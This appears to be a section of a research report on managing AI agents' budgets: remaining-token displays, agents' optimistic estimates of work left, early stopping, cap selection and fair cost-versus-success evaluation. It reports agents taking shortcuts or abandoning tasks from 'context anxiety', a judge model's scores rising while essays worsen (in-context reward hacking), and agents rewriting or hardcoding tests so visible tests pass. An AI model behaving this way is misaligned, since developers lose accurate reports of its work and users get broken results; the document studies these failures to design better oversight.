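Showing a model how much of its context window remains has caused more trouble. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 automatically receive the number of tokens left after each tool call. An early 2026 version of Anthropic's *Context windows* compares a model without this count to a cooking show contestant without a clock. It says Anthropic trained the two models to use the count to keep working until the very end.

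Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, observed the opposite. Its *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes a model that took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when its token limit seemed near, even with plenty of room left. Cognition calls this "context anxiety". The model also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave these wrong estimates as very precise figures.

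An instruction at the start of the conversation wasn't enough to prevent this, so Cognition repeated it at the end of the prompt. Cognition also turned on a window of 1 million tokens but used only 200,000 of them, and the model then worked normally because the apparent limit was far away. The account is evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but Cognition doesn't report how often.

In its guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic warns that Claude may try to wrap up near the context limit. Its sample prompt tells the model that the harness will shorten the history automatically, so it should not stop early. By mid-2026, Anthropic still sent the automatic count of remaining tokens to Claude Sonnet 5 and some older models, but not to newer ones such as Fable 5. For Fable 5, the company reportedly advises against showing remaining-token counts at all. If a harness has to show them, the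 advice is to add that there is ample context left.

This fits the distinction Pardo and colleagues draw. If the harness can summarise the history when the context window fills, the agent can keep working, and hurrying only makes the work worse. If a spending cap will end the run, the agent needs enough warning to submit what it has.

### Can an agent tell how much work is left?

Knowing that 20 calls remain helps an agent only if it can judge whether the job needs 10 or 50. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, doing web research, fixing software bugs from SWE-bench, and ordering stock for a simulated warehouse under limits on money, time and space.

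Lin and colleagues first recorded complete runs without telling the agent about a budget. Then they replayed each run to the same model, one step at a time. At every step before the last, the model saw the history so far and how much it had used. It had to give a lower and an upper estimate of how much more it needed, or declare the task impossible. The researchers compared each answer with what happened in the rest of the recorded run.

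Suppose an agent had used 1,000 tokens and went on to solve a puzzle with another 800. An estimate of 700 to 900 more tokens would count as correct, and 300 to 500 would be too optimistic. A very wide range would also contain the right answer, so one of the scores is lower for wider ranges.

All five models were too optimistic on all four kinds of task. They underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On successful SWE-bench runs, the estimated range contained the right figure between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. Weaker models tended to be more optimistic.

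A model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at predicting what the task will take. On web research, Opus 4.7 succeeded most often (75.8%), but its predicted ranges were right only 23.1% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded slightly less often (71.1%), but its ranges were right 36.5% of the time.

The models also recognised failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their estimates became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

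Simple arithmetic can sometimes replace the model's judgement. If a warehouse agent has spent $30,000 in the first three of twelve rounds, a harness can calculate that it will spend another $90,000 at the same rate. Lin and colleagues found that this method often predicted spending about as well as the models did, although the models were usually better at predicting the use of storage space. The method works only when the number of remaining rounds is known, as it is in the warehouse task but not when an agent is looking for a bug.

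Training helps with part of the problem. After training on examples from the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged whether a run would succeed about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%. Estimating the amount was harder, and even after further reinforcement learning, the model's range contained the right figure only 47% of the time. When Lin and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, the model called every task impossible or exploited the reward with answers in an invalid format. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when tested on another.

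### Stopping when the agent expects to fail

Late warnings can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if the harness ended each run the first time the model declared the task impossible:

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False alarms per check in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
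| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The overall success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks. They were close to zero on web research, where the runs were so short that most ended before the model raised an alarm.

Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 40 fail. If early stopping saves half the money spent on failures but loses three successes, the developer saves $20, or about $7 for each lost success. Early stopping is worthwhile if the developer values a success at less than that.

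The false-alarm rates apply to single checks, and a long run has many. If each check had an independent 2.2% chance of a false alarm, 20 checks would stop 36% of successful runs. The actual losses were much smaller, so the false alarms were probably concentrated in a few runs. A harness could wait for two alarms in a row, which would stop fewer successful runs but let failing runs continue longer.

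The savings don't include the tokens used to ask the model for its estimates, which in the experiment it gave after the original run had ended. A live system would need an extra model call for each check, and each call would have to process the history again. Checking every fifth or tenth step would use fewer tokens. The stall detectors described earlier need no model call, but they can miss an agent that is heading for failure without repeating anything.

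### A score that rises while the work gets worse

An agent can misjudge its budget, but it can't raise the harness's count by writing persuasively, though it can raise a language model's quality score that way.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one model play both an author and a judge. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author used the score and suggestions to rewrite it. They repeated this five times for each of 23 essays. Three human readers with a background in the humanities scored each version using the same criteria, and no reader saw more than one version from the same series.

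With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then rated the rewritten essays much higher than the readers did. In the last round, the readers' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The judge and the readers agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. Readers saw little or no lasting improvement in depth, detail or style.

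Each new essay responded to the judge's comments on the last one, so the loop favoured essays that the judge liked, even though no training changed the model's weights. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, and it can happen without the model planning to deceive the judge.

Pan and colleagues also scored the essays with a second copy of the judge that saw only one version at a time, and its scores stayed close to the readers'. They suggest that the author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model. But the second judge had the same weights and presumably the same blind spots, so the conversation history must have played a large part in the first judge's scores. A judge whose last feedback called for more vivid detail may raise the score for an attempt to add it, even if the essay reads worse.

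The other results also suggest that the shared history affects the judge's scores. When the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores drifted away from the readers' scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant.

The problem was milder with GPT-4. Its scores were still too high, but the readers' ratings also rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, and judging an essay is more subjective than checking a program, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current agents. The author also received the score and the written comments together, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the essays would have got worse with the comments alone.

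### Visible and hidden tests

Tests are harder to game than a judge's opinion, but a program can pass all the tests an agent can see and still be wrong. In the auth.ts example, the agent could change the three failing tests to accept the faulty behaviour. It could also write code that recognises the three usernames in the tests and returns the expected result for each. Either way, the display would read "3 of 3 tests pass", but users still could not log in.

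Even an agent that isn't trying to cheat can end up with a wrong fix that passes the visible tests. Suppose 30% of its attempts are correct, and 10% of its wrong fixes happen to pass. Out of 100 attempts, 37 pass, of which 30 are correct and 7 are wrong. If the agent keeps trying until the tests pass, its final fix is correct in 30 out of 37 cases, or 81%.

The result is much worse on a hard task, because an agent that fails more often has more chances to find a wrong solution that passes the tests. If only 3 of 100 attempts are correct, about 10 of the 97 wrong ones also pass, so only 24% of the finished fixes are correct. In both cases, every finished run has a perfect visible score.

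Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, can reveal the difference. If a group of agents passes the visible tests 100% of the time and the hidden ones only 24%, the visible score is a poor guide to their work. The agents may have cheated, but they may also have made an honest fix that missed a case, or the hidden tests may require something the task description didn't mention. A developer has to read the code to find out which.

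### What hiding the score costs

Hiding the score from an agent removes the most direct way to game it. The agent can't write code for a specific test it has never seen, or keep revising an essay to please a judge whose verdict it never receives.

It also removes information the agent could use to improve its work, such as the replayed score that showed that the first edit had failed in the Hextris repair.

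An agent that can't see its score also lacks a signal that it can stop. If the coding agents that Cim and colleagues studied had seen the official test results, they would not have needed most of the checks they ran after their first correct patch, but they could also have kept changing their code until it passed the tests.

One compromise is to show the agent some of the tests and hold back the rest until it submits its work. The agent still gets useful feedback, and the developer can use the hidden tests as a separate check.

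The hidden tests remain a fair measure only if the agent can't try again after failing them. Suppose that, on the hard task above, they catch 90% of the wrong fixes that pass the visible tests. If the agent has to keep trying until it passes both sets, 76% of its finished fixes are correct instead of 24%. But every finished run now has a perfect score on both sets, so the developer can't tell which 24% are wrong. Measuring the remaining errors would take a third set of tests not used in the retries.

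For work that tests can't check, the experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests using a judge that hasn't seen the earlier versions. This takes little compute, because the judge reads one version instead of the whole conversation. The judge can still have fixed preferences that an author learns to satisfy, so occasional human ratings remain useful.

A harness could also report specific problems to the agent instead of an overall score. The agent can see what to fix from "Login fails if the password contains a space", while "7 out of 10" mainly gives it a number to raise. But a list of problems can become a target too, if the agent fixes only what is on it.

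Finally, the harness can hide the score from the agent and use it to decide when to stop or which version to submit. The agent then can't respond to the score, but choosing the highest-scoring of 20 versions still favours versions whose scores are too high. A hidden score therefore also needs an independent check if the harness uses it to choose the result.

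## How much task success does a budget cost?

A cap limits spending on runs that would fail anyway, but if it is too low, it also cuts off runs that would have succeeded. The right cap depends on how long successful runs take and how much a success is worth.

### A worked choice of cap

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It finishes 60 at step 10, 25 at step 25 and 10 at step 60, and it never finishes the other 5. With a cap of 25 steps per task, the 60 short tasks use 600 steps and the other 40 use 1,000, for a total of 1,600.

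| Cap | Tasks completed | Steps used | Steps per completed task | Extra steps per extra completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 1,000 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 25 | 85 | 1,600 | 18.8 | 24 |
| 60 | 95 | 2,125 | 22.4 | 52.5 |
| 200 | 95 | 2,825 | 29.7 | No extra completions |

Raising the cap from 25 to 60 adds 35 steps to each of the 15 unfinished tasks. Only 10 of them succeed, so each extra success takes an average of 52.5 additional steps. Raising the cap further to 200 adds 700 steps and no successes.

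The best of these caps is 60 if a success is worth 100 steps to the developer, 25 if it is worth 40 steps, and 10 if it is worth 20. One way to value a success is to ask what a person would charge for the same work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent is worth running there as long as it finds improvements for less.

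Counting steps understates the cost of a high cap, because the model rereads a longer history at each later step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, as in the first section, raising the cap from 10 to 25 takes about 430,000 more input tokens per extra success, and raising it from 25 to 60 takes about 2.3 million. With a cap of 200, the five hopeless tasks use 77% of all the tokens. Prompt caching narrows these differences but doesn't remove them.

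The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular recommend looking at cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), this figure fell and then rose as the budget grew. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, while a very large one mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong.

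In the example, the cost per success is lowest with a cap of 10. That cap suits a developer who has more tasks than they can afford to run and doesn't mind which ones get done. A developer who needs all 100 tasks done should look at the cost of each extra success instead, because a cap of 10 leaves 40 tasks unfinished.

A developer can calculate all four rows from one set of runs capped at 200 steps by recording the step at which each run finished. METR (2026) points out that this works only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. Budget Tracker's results on coding tasks suggest that the expected budget can affect behaviour, so a developer who shows the agent its cap should test each cap separately.

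### Fewer calls without fewer successes

A cost penalty in training can save calls without cutting runs off. On GAIA's long research questions, Ye and colleagues found that CARE-PO reduced calls at all three model sizes they tried, and that success rose or stayed about the same:

| Model | Untrained | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 31.9%, 7.60 calls |
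| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

The number of calls fell by 8% to 59%. Success rose by 3.4 to 6.1 points in five of the six settings. In the sixth, the 9B model with low effort, it fell by 0.4 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

More than half of the saving in that sixth setting came from runs that had reached the 20-call cap before training. After training, only 1.4% of runs reached it. A lower cap might have worked just as well. Stopping the untrained model at 10 calls would have saved about 1.6 calls per question on those runs alone, a third of what CARE-PO saved, and would have lost very few successes among them because almost all ended in a wrong answer. But it would also have cut off runs that needed 11 to 19 calls, some of which may have been correct. Ye and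 colleagues didn't compare CARE-PO with a lower cap, so we don't know how much of the benefit required training.

Some of the low-effort model's reduction in calls came from reaching correct answers in fewer steps. On the 37 questions that it and the untrained model both answered correctly in every run, it made 57.5% fewer calls. A cap can shorten a successful run only by stopping it before it finishes.

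The results were worse on four benchmarks with easier questions, most of which require only two facts. The 9B model lost accuracy on all four at both effort levels. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. On Bamboogle, another of the four, the low-effort model averaged 0.50 calls per question, so it must have answered at least half of the questions without looking anything up.

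The 4B and 27B models did better than the 9B model. The 27B model did not differ significantly from its untrained version at either effort setting. The 4B model was not significantly worse at either setting, and at high effort it was significantly better on three of the four benchmarks. The 9B model had also cut its calls the most. At low effort, it made 23% as many calls as before training, compared with 35% for the 27B model and 48% for the 4B model.

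### Why some savings are free

Whether cutting calls reduces task success depends on how many calls the agent can spare. On GAIA, a judge model classed 61% of the untrained 9B model's calls as removable. That leaves about 3.2 necessary calls per question, close to the 3.42 that the low-effort model made. About a fifth of the calls that the penalty eliminated were necessary, according to the judge. On a long question, the agent may have another way to find the same fact, but on a question that needs two searches, losing one removes half the evidence.

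*AdaTIR*'s results with mathematics and search show a similar difference. Its 7B model almost entirely stopped using the Python interpreter on GSM8K's school-level problems without losing accuracy, but the savings were smaller on harder competition problems. In averages over 16 attempts per problem, *AdaTIR* cut calls by 28% on AIME 2024 while accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%, and by 22% on AIME 2025 with no real change in accuracy. On AMC 2023, it cut calls by 29% and accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.3%.

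On questions that required web searches, the same method reduced a 3B model's calls only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question. One possible reason is that a model can learn to do arithmetic without a calculator but can't work out a fact it has never seen. Another, according to the paper, is that training stopped after 200 steps, before the penalty had much effect.

*AdaTIR* also includes a comparison with OTC (the method called OTC-PO above) on a 1.5B mathematics model. The baseline is ToRL, which trains a model to use tools and rewards only correct answers:

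| Method | Call limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL | 3 | 23.3%, 2.2 calls | 23.3%, 2.3 calls |
| OTC | 3 | 20.0%, 1.1 calls | 20.0%, 1.1 calls |
| ToRL | 1 | 26.7%, 0.9 calls | 26.7%, 1.0 calls |
| AdaTIR | 1 | 33.3%, 0.5 calls | 26.7%, 0.7 calls |

OTC halved the calls but lost accuracy, while AdaTIR reduced calls without losing any. This is weak evidence that AdaTIR's penalty is better, because the two methods had different call limits and ToRL's own score changes with the limit. Each contest also has only 30 problems, so OTC's loss is one problem per contest and AdaTIR's gain is two problems in one of them.

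Cutting tool calls can raise accuracy if the tools mislead the model. The efficiency term in *ToolSciVer* reduced calls and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points. Without training, access to the same tools lowered the accuracy of four of five models on one of the two benchmarks. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, fell from 74.8% to 66.8%. *ToolSciVer* tested the efficiency term with a prompt that encouraged tool use, so there were probably more unnecessary calls to remove than in normal use.

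Small differences in any of these results should be read with caution. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that scores on a multi-turn test of tool use varied by up to about 3 points with the random seed alone, and by another 6 to 8 points with how the harness formatted the conversation history. CARE-PO's gains on GAIA are more reliable than most, because Ye and colleagues averaged three runs and gave every method the same prompt.

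### What a low cap does to a measured capability

An agent that fails a task under a capped budget may be unable to do the task or may only have run out of budget. In 2026, evaluators began testing frontier models with much larger budgets to distinguish the two cases.

AISI and Irregular tested models on hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a 10-million-token cap would have made those tasks look beyond the models' ability. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones did.

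The success rate rose by about the same amount each time AISI doubled the token budget. If each doubling adds 5 percentage points, gaining 5 points requires 1 million more tokens when the budget goes from 1 million to 2 million, but 32 million more when it goes from 32 million to 64 million. Even so, a run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures how the token budget affects models' time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models' horizon was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI has said elsewhere that the longest task in this suite is 12 hours.

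A low cap affects long tasks most, because agents need more tokens for them. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The cap also changes how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI's estimated trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A fixed cap can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's.

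Larger budgets don't help everywhere. In a study by AISI researchers, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the highest level that evaluators typically use:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
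|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Gains on the two programming benchmarks were small because their usual budgets are already large. Budgets still matter for programming, since AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%.

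How a failed run ends helps show whether the cap was too low. When the models received no feedback, 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only 8% used up the budget. On TerminalBench, 34% used up the budget, so a higher cap may have helped there.

These scores reflect the best answer a model submitted, so they can be higher than what a user would get. The models could submit an answer many times, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The success rate didn't drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept their correct answers.

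A developer can also divide a budget among several short attempts. With the largest budgets, ten attempts that shared the tokens solved more tasks than one long attempt did, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts solved more tasks than one only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, or at least 2.3 million per attempt. With less, no attempt had enough tokens to finish. The developer also needs a way to tell which of the ten attempts is right.

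Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. This is compatible with AISI's results, because a 50-million-token run that costs $10 is still cheap compared with several hours of an expert's time. Evaluators can set a cap far too low even where the returns on very high spending are poor.

### Comparing two systems fairly

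*Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) recommends comparing two agents' success at the same cost, or their cost at similar success. If neither is possible, an evaluator can report success and cost side by side. Suppose agent A completes 70 of 100 tasks for $100 and agent B completes 80 for $200. B's ten extra successes cost another $100, or $10 each, so B is the better choice if a success is worth more than $10.

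The number of steps per success has to include steps from failed runs. In the cap example, successful runs average 19.2 steps whether the cap is 60 or 200. With failed runs included, the agent uses 22.4 steps per success at a cap of 60 and 29.7 at a cap of 200. An evaluator who averages only the successful runs would miss the 700 extra steps wasted at the higher cap.

Any score that combines success and cost contains an exchange rate between the two. *AdaTIR* uses "tool productivity", which is accuracy divided by the average number of calls, so a model that answered even one question correctly and never called a tool would have infinite productivity. By this measure, OTC's model was 72% more productive than ToRL's on AIME 2024, although it solved one problem fewer. On GSM8K, AdaTIR's 7B model scored about 42 times as high as the ordinary GRPO model, although its accuracy was only 1.8 points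 higher.

Ye and colleagues use a more moderate score:

score = success rate × (1 − average calls ÷ 20)

The 20 in the formula is the cap on calls. For the low-effort 9B model, saving one call raises the score as much as gaining 2.4 points of success. With a cap of 100, saving a call would be worth about 0.4 points. The exchange rate therefore comes from a technical setting, not from the value of a success or a call. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the 9B model trained with OTC-PO scores higher than the untrained one (0.627 to 0.544), although its success rate is 5.2 points lower.

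Ye and colleagues acknowledge the problem and base their main conclusions on success and calls separately. They also recalculated the scores with caps of 30, 50 and 100, and one of CARE-PO's two settings still came first on GAIA at every model size.

METR describes a version in which the evaluator states how many dollars a success is worth. If a success is worth $5, agent A above is worth 70 × $5 − $100 = $250 and agent B is worth $200. At $20 per success, A is worth $1,300 and B $1,400. Readers who value a success differently can redo the calculation if the evaluator has published each agent's number of successes and cost.

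Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a new model may cost more per task than an old one because it completes longer tasks, or because it uses more computation on tasks of the same length. Only the second makes it more expensive relative to a person doing the same work, so comparisons between old and new models should separate the two.

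### Letting the user choose the effort

A developer who trains with one fixed penalty decides the trade-off for every user. Many commercial models have an effort setting that leaves some of that choice to the user. McFadyen and colleagues used high or extra-high effort in all their tests. The setting influences how much work the model does but doesn't limit it, so it can't replace a cap.

In CARE-PO, the penalty for a call near the reference budget is 2.25 times as large with the low-effort tag as with the high-effort tag, and failed runs get more credit for the evidence they found if the tag is high. Ye and colleagues also trained a 9B model with the same reward for both tags, and found that the wording of the tag alone did little to make the extra calls useful. The high-effort tag raised success on GAIA by only 1.4 points over low effort, compared with 4.0 points with the different rewards.

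More effort doesn't always increase success. On GAIA, high effort added about one call and 4.0 points for the 9B model. For the 4B model it added 2.6 calls and no successes, and for the 27B model it added 0.9 calls while success was 2.7 points lower. Developers should therefore measure each level before offering it as an upgrade. The best level also depends on the task. For the 9B model on 2WikiMultihopQA, high effort recovered more than half of the accuracy that low effort had lost.

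### Extending a budget on request

A developer can start each task with a low cap and let the agent ask for more steps. In the cap example, 15 tasks are unfinished at step 25. If the agent asks for 35 more steps only on the 10 tasks it can finish, it completes 95 tasks in 1,950 steps, compared with 2,125 under a fixed cap of 60.

The saving depends on the agent identifying hopeless tasks. Lin and colleagues' agents often still predicted success late in runs that failed, although stopping them when they gave up did save tokens. If the agent also asks for more steps on four of the five hopeless tasks, the total rises to 2,090 steps and the saving shrinks from 175 to 35.

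The harness also has to save the agent's work. If it restarts the 15 unfinished tasks from the beginning with a cap of 60, the total is 2,500 steps, more than if the cap had been 60 from the start.

A harness can require evidence of progress before it grants an extension, such as a test that has started to pass since the last request. This rule may deny an extension to an agent that has spent 25 steps finding a bug and is about to fix it. If the developer trains the agent with extensions, the penalty should apply to the extra steps too. Otherwise, nothing discourages the agent from requesting an extension every time. There still has to be a final cap, or the agent could keep getting another 35 steps indefinitely.
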